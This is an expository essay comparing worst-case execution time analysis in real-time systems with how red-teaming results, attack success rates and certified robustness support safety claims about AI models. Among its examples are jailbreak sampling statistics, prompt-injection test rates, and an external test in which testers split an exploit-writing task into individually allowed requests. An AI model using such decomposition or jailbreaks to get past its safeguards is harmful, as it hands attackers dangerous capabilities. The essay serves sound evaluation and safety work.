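# Can the worst result found in adversarial testing support a worst-case safety claim about an AI model? A comparison with worst-case execution time analysis

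## Measured maxima in timing tests and in red-teaming

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce correct results by a deadline. In a car's anti-lock brakes, for example, a correct command to release a wheel is useless if it comes after the car has skidded. Graydon and Bate (2013) use such a braking system as their worked example in *Realistic Safety Cases for the Timing of Systems*, and they call a system "hard real-time" if a missed deadline might be catastrophic. To show that such a system will meet its deadlines, engineers want to know the worst-case execution time (WCET) of each program in it, which is the longest time the program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and all starting states of that hardware. They can seldom find the WCET exactly. Instead, they can run the program many times and record the longest time they see, or they can prove an upper limit that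 no run will exceed. Engineers have long disagreed about whether the measured figure is good enough.

Developers of AI models now face a similar question. Before a release, they commission red-teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. They publish how often the attacks worked. Whether the highest figure describes the model at its worst depends largely on what kind of number it is.

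### Why running time varies

The same program can take very different times on different runs. Some of the variation comes from the input, which determines which branches the processor takes and how many times it repeats each loop. The rest comes from the state of the processor when the program starts. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. On a typical desktop chip, a read from the cache takes about four clock cycles, and a read from main memory takes around 200. Processors also overlap instructions and predict which way a branch will go before evaluating it. On older chips, an engineer could look up the time of each instruction in the manual and add them up. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, reports that on modern chips the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude with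 the state of the processor.

Engineers also cannot start every test from the worst state, because on many powerful processors nobody can identify that state. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a Motorola chip on which a slow read from memory could make the whole program finish sooner. The delay kept the processor from mispredicting a branch, and a misprediction would have filled the cache with useless instructions and added more time than the slow read did.

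Engineers could measure a program's worst-case execution time in a single run if they knew the worst input and the worst starting state. They don't, and there are usually far too many combinations to try them all, so they run a subset and record the longest time. They call this the high-water mark, a term used here for the worst value observed in any kind of testing. Betts, Merriam and Bernat (2010), in *Hybrid measurement-based WCET analysis at the source level using object-level traces*, explain that this method assumes the tests represent real operation and that, with enough of them, the longest observed time comes close to the true worst case. They add that there is no guarantee of this unless the tests have covered every path through the program and every relevant state of the hardware. Graydon and Bate report that most developers use the high-water mark anyway, although in general nobody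 can work out how likely it is to be too low, or by how much. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) warns that for current systems, too, measurements give realistic figures but risk underestimating the worst case.

The alternative is a proven bound, a value shown by proof, under stated assumptions, never to be exceeded. Engineers usually obtain one by static timing analysis, which works from the program and a model of the processor without running anything. The three figures then stand in a fixed order:

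high-water mark ≤ WCET ≤ proven bound

The left-hand relation holds because the longest of some runs cannot be longer than the longest of all runs. The right-hand one holds by construction, provided the proof's assumptions are true. Wilhelm and colleagues complain that the literature often uses "WCET" for both the true value and estimates of it, which hides the difference between them.

A measured maximum can exceed the product's true worst case if the program tested differs from the one in the product. Engineers often add code to record times, and that code itself takes time to run. When Betts and colleagues replaced this code with tracing hardware in one small benchmark, the WCET estimate for the main function fell from 20.3 to 11.9 microseconds.

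### A program with two steps

Suppose a program has two steps, and both depend on the same condition, *a*. Say that *a* is true when a sensor has failed.

| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* true | 100 cycles | 10 cycles | 110 cycles |
| *a* false | 10 cycles | 80 cycles | 90 cycles |

The sensor never fails on the test bench, so every test runs with *a* false. The high-water mark is therefore 90 cycles, although the WCET is 110, and it will still be 90 after a million more tests of the same sort.

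Now suppose an analyst bounds each step separately and adds the bounds. The first step takes at most 100 cycles and the second at most 80, so the program takes at most 180. This bound is correct, but the path behind it cannot occur, because *a* would have to be true in the first step and false in the second. Wilhelm and colleagues call such a path infeasible. An analyst who notices the link between the steps can exclude that path and lower the bound to 110.

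With a deadline of 100 cycles, the program passes its tests but misses the deadline when the sensor fails. With a deadline of 150, the program is safe, but the bound of 180 is too high to prove it, so the engineers must sharpen the analysis or pay for a faster processor. The measured maximum of 90 is closer than the bound to the true worst case of 110, but engineers who rely on it can approve an unsafe system. Adding a safety margin of a fifth raises it only to 108, still below the true worst case.

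### Attack success rate is an average

Red-teamers mostly report something else. Much of their work concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers assemble a set of harmful requests, put each to the model with the help of some attack method, and have a judge decide whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a filter that looks for refusal phrases, or another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of tested requests, on which the model produced the forbidden behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common form for *n* requests with up to *K* responses each:

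ASR = (number of requests with at least one successful response among the *K*) ÷ *n*

An ASR is an average over requests, whereas the WCET is a maximum over all possible runs. The timing counterpart of an ASR would be the share of runs that miss the deadline. If the sensor in the example fails on one run in a thousand, the program misses a 100-cycle deadline on 0.1% of runs, but its WCET is 110 cycles however rarely the sensor fails.

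But the formula also takes a maximum over the *K* attempts, because it counts whether at least one succeeds, and this makes the result depend heavily on *K*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1%, that chance rises from about 63% at 100 attempts to about 95% at 300, even though the model is equally vulnerable on every attempt.

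Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B, a small open model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. With one response per request, the attack success rate was zero. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, and a judge model found at least one success for half of the requests. When the researchers read the outputs informally, they put the share at about 42%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the model is old, the sample is small and nobody had validated the judge for this use. Still, a tester who stopped at one response per request would have reported a high-water mark of zero.

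The simple formula ignores differences between requests. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each request, testers will break about 43% of the requests rather than the 63% the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a distribution. Under this model, the simple formula works for an attacker who draws a new request every time, but not for one who keeps trying the same request.

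Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With an extra layer of detection switched on, 2.05% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%) had at least one success. Either percentage alone would give a very different impression of the same test. If every scenario had been equally weak and every attempt independent, a 2.05% success rate would have led to at least one success in about 39 scenarios. The successes were therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, and the average doesn't show which ones.

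*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rule under which a request counts as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each of ten independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, the chance that the request counts as broken is 35% under this "all" rule and practically 100% under the "any" rule, which requires only one success. The "all" rule is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but it is the wrong rule for a worst-case claim, because an attacker who needs one harmful answer can discard the other nine.

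### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that we can often conclude very little from one ASR being higher than another. An ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, and this probability has no definite value until the testers specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals they mean, and under what conditions the attacker works. They consider two ASRs comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR actually measures the probability it is supposed to measure (measurement validity).

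Their analogy is a drug trial. Nobody would call a new drug better because more of its patients were alive after two years than the old drug's patients were after three. They find the equivalent in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, where the first scored 89% and the second 31%. The first method got 392 responses per request, and a request counted as broken if a selected response succeeded. The second got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will yield at least one success in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The first method may be better, but we can't conclude that from these scores.

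They also sent Llama 2-7B a set of unaltered requests 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, and reached an ASR of 83%. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier evaluation of the same model had scored 88%. They note that the figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Still, the result should concern anyone who ranks attacks, because the specialised method is not clearly better than plain repetition.

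Measurement validity can fail in less visible ways. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two models that both truly fail on half of the requests, yet produce expected ASRs of 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, but catches 76% of the second model's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests on political activities in a benchmark of supposedly forbidden requests. They found one whose answer would clearly break the developer's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable.

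Much of their evidence comes from Llama 2, which is several generations old, but their argument depends on arithmetic and on what testers choose to count, not on the model. They exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where testers aim to produce an example of bad behaviour and don't compute a rate.

### Three things called the worst result

That exemption helps with an ambiguity, because people use "the worst red-team result" for at least three quantities.

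In red-teaming, the reported maximum is often the highest attack success rate (ASR) over a range of attack methods. In the main benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, the strongest of eight methods against Llama 2 reached 30% when a judge model scored the responses. This is a maximum of averages, which has no close equivalent in timing analysis. It isn't even a lower bound on the corresponding true rate. Sampling error alone makes 15 successes in 50 requests compatible with a rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%, and the highest of eight noisy averages tends to be too high by luck. The choice of judge changes the figure even more, and timing a program involves no such judgment. For the same model and requests, the highest ASR was 60% under a trained classifier and 92% under a filter that looked only for refusal phrases. The method that scored 92% translated requests into less common languages,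 and it scored 2% under the judge model. Nguyen and colleagues also read the final responses of another model, Vicuna, to these translated requests and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

Others mean only whether any attempt succeeded. The order from timing analysis does carry over to this meaning, because a single confirmed failure shows that the true worst case is at least that bad, just as one run of 110 cycles shows that the WCET is at least 110. The judge has to be right about only one output, which a person can check. When an attempt succeeds, most of the objections of Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply, since it doesn't matter how many attempts the testers made or how they chose the requests. Both matter again if no attempt succeeds.

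The third meaning, the most severe output, is the closest to the WCET because it concerns how bad an output can be rather than how often the model fails. A model that gives mildly improper answers to 30% of requests may be much less dangerous than one that gives a single usable recipe for a catastrophe in a million attempts. An ASR doesn't capture this difference; Nguyen and colleagues criticize it for combining compliance, severity, cost and configuration into one number. Unlike running time, severity does not lie on a single scale. Anthropic grades jailbreaks on four: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain them. A narrow jailbreak that anyone can find and a broad one that takes an expert months have no natural order, so someone has to decide which is worse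 before a maximum can be defined.

### Four claims of falling strength

Developers can use red-team results to support quite different statements about a given harm. From strongest to weakest:

1. No input causes the harm.
2. No attacker with a stated budget can cause it.
3. Its probability over a stated pattern of use is below *p*.
4. Testers with a stated effort found nothing worse.

In the two-step program, the proof supports a claim of the first form, that no input makes the program take more than 180 cycles. The tests support a claim of the fourth form, that a given number of runs on this bench produced nothing above 90 cycles. It is a mistake to use the number from the tests in a claim of the first form. The claim that no input makes the program take more than 90 cycles is false, even though it is consistent with every test result.

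A claim about all inputs is the easiest to refute, since one confirmed counterexample is enough. A claim about a budget needs more careful wording, because the budget might cover attempts, hours, money, or access to the model's internals, and the standard attack success rate records none of these. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success on the first query counts the same as one on the last permitted query, and proposes discounting successes that took more steps. This compares the effort behind attacks more fairly, but the undiscounted curve of successes against queries is more useful for judging whether an attacker with 400 queries can succeed. A budget claim also has to specify what chance of success it treats as negligible, because the model's output may be partly random. For example, an attacker with 100 attempts and a one-in-a-million chance on each will succeed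 in about one of every 10,000 campaigns.

The probability claim concerns the model's traffic rather than the attacker. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and 1% of those succeed. The probability of harm, *p*, is then one in a million per request, so a service that handles ten million requests a day will have about ten failures a day. The figure holds only for that traffic. If a working attack spreads online and harmful requests become a hundred times more common, *p* rises with them even though the model has not changed. A budget claim does not by itself establish a probability claim, because a claim limited to 400 queries does not cover users who send 4,000.

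The fourth claim is a report of what happened, and it can be accurate. Anthropic writes that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, one was permitted work, and in the other ten the testers had divided the task into requests that were each allowed on their own. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. This account gives both the worst result found and the effort spent looking for it, which makes it far more informative than a bare percentage. But it would still be a true account of those 74 hours if one more hour of testing had turned up a universal jailbreak.

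## The case for accepting only proven bounds on running time

A measured high-water mark can only approach the WCET from below, and Wilhelm and colleagues hold that only methods that approach it from above can guarantee anything. They still see a use for measurements, which give developers a feeling for ordinary running times and can show that a bound is far too high.

In *Real Time Spent on Real Time* (2020), Reinhard Wilhelm, the survey's first author, treats "conservative" as a yes-or-no property that depends on whether any run can exceed the estimate. He objects that "more conservative", a phrase engineers often use to compare estimates, has no clear meaning for an unproven estimate. Raising such an estimate may bring it closer to the true worst case or, if it is already too high, take it further away. In the two-step program, an engineer who doesn't know that the WCET is 110 cycles can't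 tell whether the measured maximum plus its margin, 108, is slightly below it or well above it.

No method can bound the running time of every program, because such a method would also determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which has no general solution. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by limiting every loop and recursion in their programs. The processor can then be in only finitely many states during a run, though still far too many to examine one by one.

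### From machine code to a bound

Static timing analysis starts from the machine code, because the compiler determines which instructions the processor will execute and where the data will lie in memory. The commercial tool aiT, from AbsInt, a company Wilhelm co-founded in 1998, first reconstructs the program's control flow as a graph. The nodes are basic blocks, stretches of code that the processor executes from beginning to end without branching, and the arrows are the possible jumps between them. Reconstructing the graph is difficult when the program computes the target of a jump only as it runs.

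Next, the tool computes a range of possible values for each register at each point in the program. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass through a loop, and the loop ends when the counter reaches 100. From the counter's range, the tool can compute that the loop runs at most 100 times. The ranges also show which memory addresses an instruction may read. If the tool can't find a limit for a loop, the user has to supply one in an annotation.

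The tool then bounds the time of each basic block, which depends on the state of the processor when the block begins. It uses abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, to compute an abstract state that covers every state that can occur at that point, and perhaps some that can't, without following each one separately. Suppose a cache has room for two items and evicts the least recently used. Two paths through the program meet, one leaving *x* and *y* in the cache and the other leaving *y* and *z*. The analysis keeps only *y*, the one item certain to be there, and records the older of its two possible ages, since that determines how soon *y* might be evicted. If the next instruction reads *y*, the tool has proved that the read is fast and can count about four cycles instead of 200. If the instruction reads *x*, the tool has to allow for the slow read.

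Wilhelm calls a cache miss, or anything else that makes an instruction take longer than its fastest time, a "timing accident". Conceptually, the analysis starts by assuming every accident happens, then subtracts the penalty for each one it can prove impossible. Missing information can therefore only raise the bound.

Pipelines, the parts of a processor that overlap instructions, are harder to analyse than caches because the possible states of most pipelines can't be summarised as compactly. The tool has to follow each possible state individually. It also has to separate cases that differ in timing, such as the first pass through a loop, which is often slow because it loads the instructions into the cache. If that pass takes 20 cycles and each of the other 99 takes 10, the loop needs 1,010 cycles, but an analysis that applies the same bound to every pass gives 2,000.

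Finally, path analysis looks for the longest route through the graph. Thirty branches in a row already give about a billion routes, so the tool doesn't list them. It writes the problem as an integer linear program, which asks for the whole numbers that maximise a sum under a set of linear constraints. For the two-step program, let *s*₁ and *f*₁ be the number of times the processor takes the slow and the fast branch of the first step, and *s*₂ and *f*₂ the same for the second. The solver maximises

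100*s*₁ + 10*f*₁ + 80*s*₂ + 10*f*₂

subject to *s*₁ + *f*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ + *f*₂ = 1, because each step runs once. Replacing *f*₁ with 1 − *s*₁ and *f*₂ with 1 − *s*₂ turns the sum into

20 + 90*s*₁ + 70*s*₂

With no other constraint, the solver sets both *s*₁ and *s*₂ to 1 and returns 180 cycles. Suppose the analysis has found, or the user has stated, that the two slow branches cannot both execute in the same run. This adds the constraint *s*₁ + *s*₂ ≤ 1, so the solver sets *s*₁ to 1 and *s*₂ to 0 and returns 110 cycles.

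The solver has to find the true maximum here, whereas a good solution is enough in many other uses of integer programming. If it stopped early at *s*₁ = 0 and *s*₂ = 1, it would return 90 cycles, which is not a bound.

These steps have changed little. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes much the same sequence for TimingProfiler, a tool similar to aiT that uses a generic model of a simple processor. The generic model is enough to look for code whose running time leaks secret data, but a safe bound for a particular chip requires a detailed model of that chip, like the ones aiT uses.

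### Timing anomalies

Measurement cannot always replace this work, even when an engineer knows the worst input and starts from what looks like the worst state, such as an empty cache. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which flew in the Airbus A340, a slow read can make a program finish sooner, so the state that looks worst may not produce the longest run.

In an invented example, a program on this chip takes 500 cycles if nothing goes wrong. A cache miss just before a branch adds 20 cycles, and a wrong prediction of the branch adds 50. If the cache is empty, the processor is still waiting for the missing instruction when the branch condition is settled, so it never fetches along the wrong path, and the run takes 520 cycles. If the instruction is already in the cache, the processor reaches the branch before the condition is settled, predicts wrongly, and takes 550 cycles. The engineer who chose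 the empty cache as the worst state records 520 cycles and misses the longer run.

Wilhelm and colleagues call this a timing anomaly, meaning a local worst case that does not lead to the worst case for the whole program. Anomalies can also arise without any guessing. If one instruction finishes early, a less urgent instruction may occupy a processor unit that a more urgent one is about to need, and the program finishes later. On most high-performance processors, an engineer therefore can't build the worst starting state by choosing the worst condition for each part.

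Small differences in the starting state can also have large effects. *Real Time Spent on Real Time* reports a result by Jan Reineke on the rules for what a cache evicts. For every rule he studied except evicting the least recently used item, a different starting state can change the number of cache misses by an amount limited only by the number of memory accesses the program makes.

Anomalies make static analysis harder too, because the tool can't treat every uncertain memory access as a cache miss. It has to follow both the hit and the miss, so the number of states grows quickly. But the tool can represent the contents of the cache as unknown, whereas each measurement on a real processor starts from one definite state.

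Hardware designers can make timing analysis easier. Wilhelm describes a pipeline that handles instructions strictly in order. Its average performance was 6–7% lower than that of a conventional in-order pipeline, but the analysis was about ten times more efficient. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) cites work from 2024 that used the proof assistant Coq to prove processor pipelines monotonic, which roughly means that a delay in one place never lets the program finish sooner.

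### How far the bounds lie above measured times

Engineers consider a static bound very good if it lies within 20% of the highest time observed in testing, according to Graydon and Bate. Complex features such as multi-level caches can make the bound more than double that time.

These percentages compare the bound with the high-water mark because nobody knows the WCET, so they combine how far the bound exceeds the WCET with how far the tests fell short of it. In the two-step program, the exact worst case of 110 cycles is 22% above the measured 90, so even a perfect bound would narrowly fail to qualify as "very good". The crude bound of 180 is 100% above the measurement but 64% above the WCET.

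Wilhelm and colleagues collected three published comparisons:

| Published | Cost of a cache miss | Excess of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 cycles | 20–30% |
| 2002 | about 25 cycles | 15% |
| 2005 | 60–200 cycles | 30–50% |

The analyses improved between 1995 and 2005, but main memory became much slower relative to the processor, so each cache hit that a tool failed to prove added more time to the bound. The paper therefore describes an excess of 30% in 2005 as great progress over the same figure in 1995. The cache's design also affects how much an analysis can prove. On the ColdFire, a single counter determined where the next item would go in every part of the cache, so the analysis could predict only a quarter of the cache's contents.

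Airbus nevertheless got useful bounds for this chip. It gave Wilhelm's group 12 tasks of several million instructions each. The proven bounds were roughly 15% above the worst observed times, about halfway between those times and the limits Airbus had set by adding safety margins to measurements. Airbus's limits must therefore have been around 30% above the worst observed times, so in this case the proven bounds were both safer and tighter. The tool's developers reported these results, but Airbus chose the programs, and the European aviation regulator later accepted the tool for several time-critical subsystems of the A380 and other Airbus planes.

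The first usable version took about 14 person-years. Each new processor required an expensive new model, and AbsInt found that hardly any two potential customers used the same processor configuration. Wilhelm complains that some companies bought cheaper measurement-based tools instead, mainly to show that they were doing something about the problem.

### How a sound method can return a wrong number

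Altmeyer, Lisper and colleagues (2015) argue in *WCET and Mixed-Criticality* that it is naive to place absolute confidence in static bounds and none in measurements. A proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and an analysis tool can be wrong about the program, the compiler or the chip.

Their simplest example is a loop whose counter is an 8-bit number, which holds values from 0 to 255. The counter starts at 254 and grows by 2 on each pass, and the loop continues as long as the counter is at most 255. An analysis that treats the counter as an ordinary mathematical number calculates that it reaches 256 after one pass and the loop ends. In the processor, 254 + 2 wraps around to 0, and the loop never ends. The analysis would return a finite bound for a program that runs forever, and adding a safety margin would not make that bound correct.

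User annotations are another source of error. Gustafsson and Ermedahl report in *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings* that, in a 2003 study of an operating system, routines of 78 to 143 instructions needed between 10 and 33 annotations each. Many loops depended on data structures that changed size as the system ran, and setting limits for them took long discussions with the system's designers. A bound covering every possible setting could also be far too high for the settings customers used, so the analysts assumed typical scenarios and excluded paths that did not interest them, including error handling. This is reasonable for studying performance in normal operation. But an analyst who excluded the sensor failure from the two-step program would "prove" a bound of 90 cycles, the same wrong figure that the tests gave.

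The processor model may also be inaccurate. Toolmakers often build it by hand from manuals, which can be incomplete or wrong, and manufacturers are reluctant to release full hardware descriptions. Altmeyer and colleagues mention three Intel processors whose rules for evicting cached data were not public until researchers worked them out through experiments. Loop limits that a tool derives from the source code may not hold for the machine code, which can have a different structure. Some compilers rearrange loops even with optimisation switched off.

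Finally, the tool may have bugs, or the theory behind it may contain a mistake. Wilhelm admits that his group published a flawed analysis, which was meant to show that certain data would miss the cache at most once. He called it "too beautiful to be correct". It ignored the cache's limited capacity, so an item could drop out sooner than predicted. Other researchers later corrected the error, and AbsInt had never built the analysis into its tools.

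Altmeyer and colleagues still think static analysis has an advantage, because engineers can list these doubts and check them one at a time. They can compare the processor model with the real chip and verify the algorithms and the software. If they measure even one run above the bound, they know at least one of the doubts is justified.

This reply is strong for the software. One doctoral project built a timing tool inside CompCert, a compiler formally proved correct, and proved the correctness of the parts that analyse loops and paths, though not the part that models the processor. A tool can instead issue a certificate with each result for a much smaller program to check. For the two-step program, the certificate could be the inequality 90*s*₁ + 70*s*₂ ≤ 90(*s*₁ + *s*₂) ≤ 90. Adding the fixed 20 cycles gives a bound of 110, which the checker can confirm without relying on the solver that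 found it. *CrossCheck I* (2026) combines a sound logic for cost bounds with a verified certificate checker, and *CrossCheck II* (2026) uses a compiler plugin to provide certified bounds for real-time C and C++ code. Outsiders can also inspect the code of open-source analysers such as *LLTA* (2026) for errors.

The reply is weaker for the processor model. A certificate can confirm that the bound follows if the first step takes at most 100 cycles, but not that this limit holds on the real chip. Wilhelm and colleagues concede that the usual ways of validating a model resemble testing, since they can find errors but can't show that there are none. Static analysis therefore still relies on tests, but they are tests of the processor model rather than of the program. This is a real gain because a toolmaker can validate the model once and reuse it for every program on that chip. But an undocumented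 feature that no test triggers can still make the bound too low. Altmeyer and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is. They find the sources of doubt easy to identify but much harder to quantify.

### Multicore processors

The assumptions become harder to defend when a chip has several cores, which run programs at the same time and share memory, connections and often a cache. A program on one core can evict data that a program on another core is about to use. An analyst can assume the worst possible interference from other cores, which makes the bound very high, or count only interference from programs that can run at the same time, which makes the bound valid only for a particular schedule. *Towards Multicore WCET Analysis* describes AbsInt's approach, which analyses each core separately and then adds the effects of interference. This is safe only if the delays can be added in this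 way, and many modern processors have features that prevent that. As of 2015, according to Altmeyer and colleagues, nobody had formally proved for any processor design that they can.

Later research has tightened the bounds. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces the overcounting of cache misses. Suppose a loop on one core reads the same item 50 times while another core accesses the shared cache only three times. The other core can evict the item at most three times, yet an earlier analysis would count all 50 reads as misses. The new method accounts for how often the other core accesses the cache and how close each item is to eviction. On 36 benchmark programs, each paired with 12 competing programs, it reduced the estimated interference by 52% on average compared with the best earlier method,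 and the total bound by 9%. For the 26 programs that could lose data from the shared cache in this way, the total bound fell by 12%.

These figures compare one bound with another, so they don't measure how far either lies above the true worst case. The hardware was also a favourable case, a model of a simple dual-core processor whose shared cache holds about one kilobyte and evicts the least recently used item. That eviction rule is the easiest to analyse, and according to Wilhelm almost no manufacturer uses it. He says that a chip intended for self-driving cars, which has eight cores, a shared bus and caches that evict items at random, contradicts nearly everything his group had learned about predictable design.

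The overview *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* (Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues, 2025) still calls timing verification "very challenging" and emphasizes what aviation regulators now expect for multicore chips. Timing analysis for graphics processors, which run thousands of operations in parallel, is at an earlier stage. At the 37th Euromicro Conference on Real-Time Systems (ECRTS 2025), Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange presented a method for bounding the running time of a single thread block, one of the many groups of threads that make up a typical program on such a chip.

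## Whether AI models can be given proven bounds

A neural network is a program too, and in one respect it is easier to bound than the code in a braking system. A typical image classifier performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons, with no loops whose length depends on the input. For about ten years, researchers have been proving limits on what such networks can output.

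Most of this work concerns certified robustness, which means a proof that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the output in a forbidden way. For an image classifier, the forbidden change is usually a different label. The aim is to guard against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network mislabel them.

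The network gives every class a score and picks the highest. In the definition used by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the true class must keep the highest score for every permitted alteration. Let *m*(*x*′) be its lead over the next-highest score on an altered image *x*′. The network is robust at the image *x* if

min *m*(*x*′) > 0, taken over every *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*

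An attacker looks for an *x*′ with a negative lead. Even if every lead the attacker finds is positive, the true minimum may be negative. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, computes a value that the lead never falls below. As in timing analysis, the true worst case lies between the worst result testers found and the worst the proof allows. Finding the true worst case exactly is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every network.

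### Interval bounds on a toy network

Consider a network that computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1

ReLU, a very common building block, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes the absolute value of *x*, so a tester who tries −0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 gets outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and the high-water mark is 0.7. The true maximum is 1, reached at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1.

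Interval bound propagation passes the whole range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is correct, but an output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once, which is impossible in the same way as the infeasible path in the two-step program. The method does not track that both ReLUs depend on the same input, and the resulting error tends to grow with each layer.

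If outputs above 1.5 are forbidden, the network is safe but the interval bound can't prove it. One remedy is to split the range at zero. The first ReLU is always 0 for negative *x* and the second is always 0 for positive *x*, so the bound is 1 in both cases. But every ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so 40 of them can produce about a trillion cases.

The other remedy is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and the bound is 1, which is the true maximum. The bound is generally not exact on larger networks, so the best verifiers use the lines to rule out as many cases as possible and split the rest.

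### Randomized smoothing

Interval methods need access to every layer, but randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier because it changes only the input and how the answers are counted. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the original image's pixels change slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies given each label can't change much.

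With Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which the winning label can't change as

*r* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, *p*₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*₁ is 90% and *p*₂ is 10%, then *r* is about 0.64 in straight-line distance between images.

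The formula is a theorem, but testers can only estimate the true shares from a sample. They use confidence limits, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used 100,000 noisy copies per image on one benchmark and 10,000 on another. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, testers can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that the label's true share is at least about 99.993%, which limits the certified distance to about 3.8*σ*.

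Here the tester samples noise from a distribution they chose, and a theorem converts the resulting average into a statement about every image within the distance, so nobody has to find the worst image. Red-teamers have no comparable theorem that would turn an average over the prompts they tried into a limit for untried prompts.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers compare methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the usual test, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An image has 3,072 values, so it can have around 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions.

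Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained to resist such attacks. The most robust by this measure labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered images.

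Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label. Melis and colleagues report 35.84% for their best network at this perturbation size, and 40.39% for SortNet, an earlier design that suits this particular test. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) had already reported 41.78%, achieved by adding generated images to the training data.

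It is tempting to read the gap between 75% and 42% as a measure of how loose the proofs are, but the two figures come from different networks. Melis and colleagues also give both figures for the same network:

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained to allow proofs | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The proof for the second network is tight, with its true worst-case accuracy on these images between 35.84% and 36.69%. The first network's worst-case accuracy could be almost anything up to 41.99%. On that network, the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved nothing for any of the first ten, after which the researchers stopped.

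Most of the gap therefore comes from the accuracy a network loses when it is trained to allow proofs. Size also plays a part, since these two networks have seven layers and Bunzel's most robust one has 94. The gap neither shows nor rules out that a better attack would break a further third of the images, and researchers have later broken many defences that looked strong when they were new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, but for a network trained to allow proofs, the larger drawback is lost accuracy. Airbus got limits that were both tighter and safer when it replaced its safety margins with proven bounds, whereas a user who insists on proof for this image task accepts a network that, even under known attacks, gets about half as many images right. The loss is smaller for smaller changes to the images. With a limit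 of 2 steps instead of 8, Melis and colleagues certify 65.08%.

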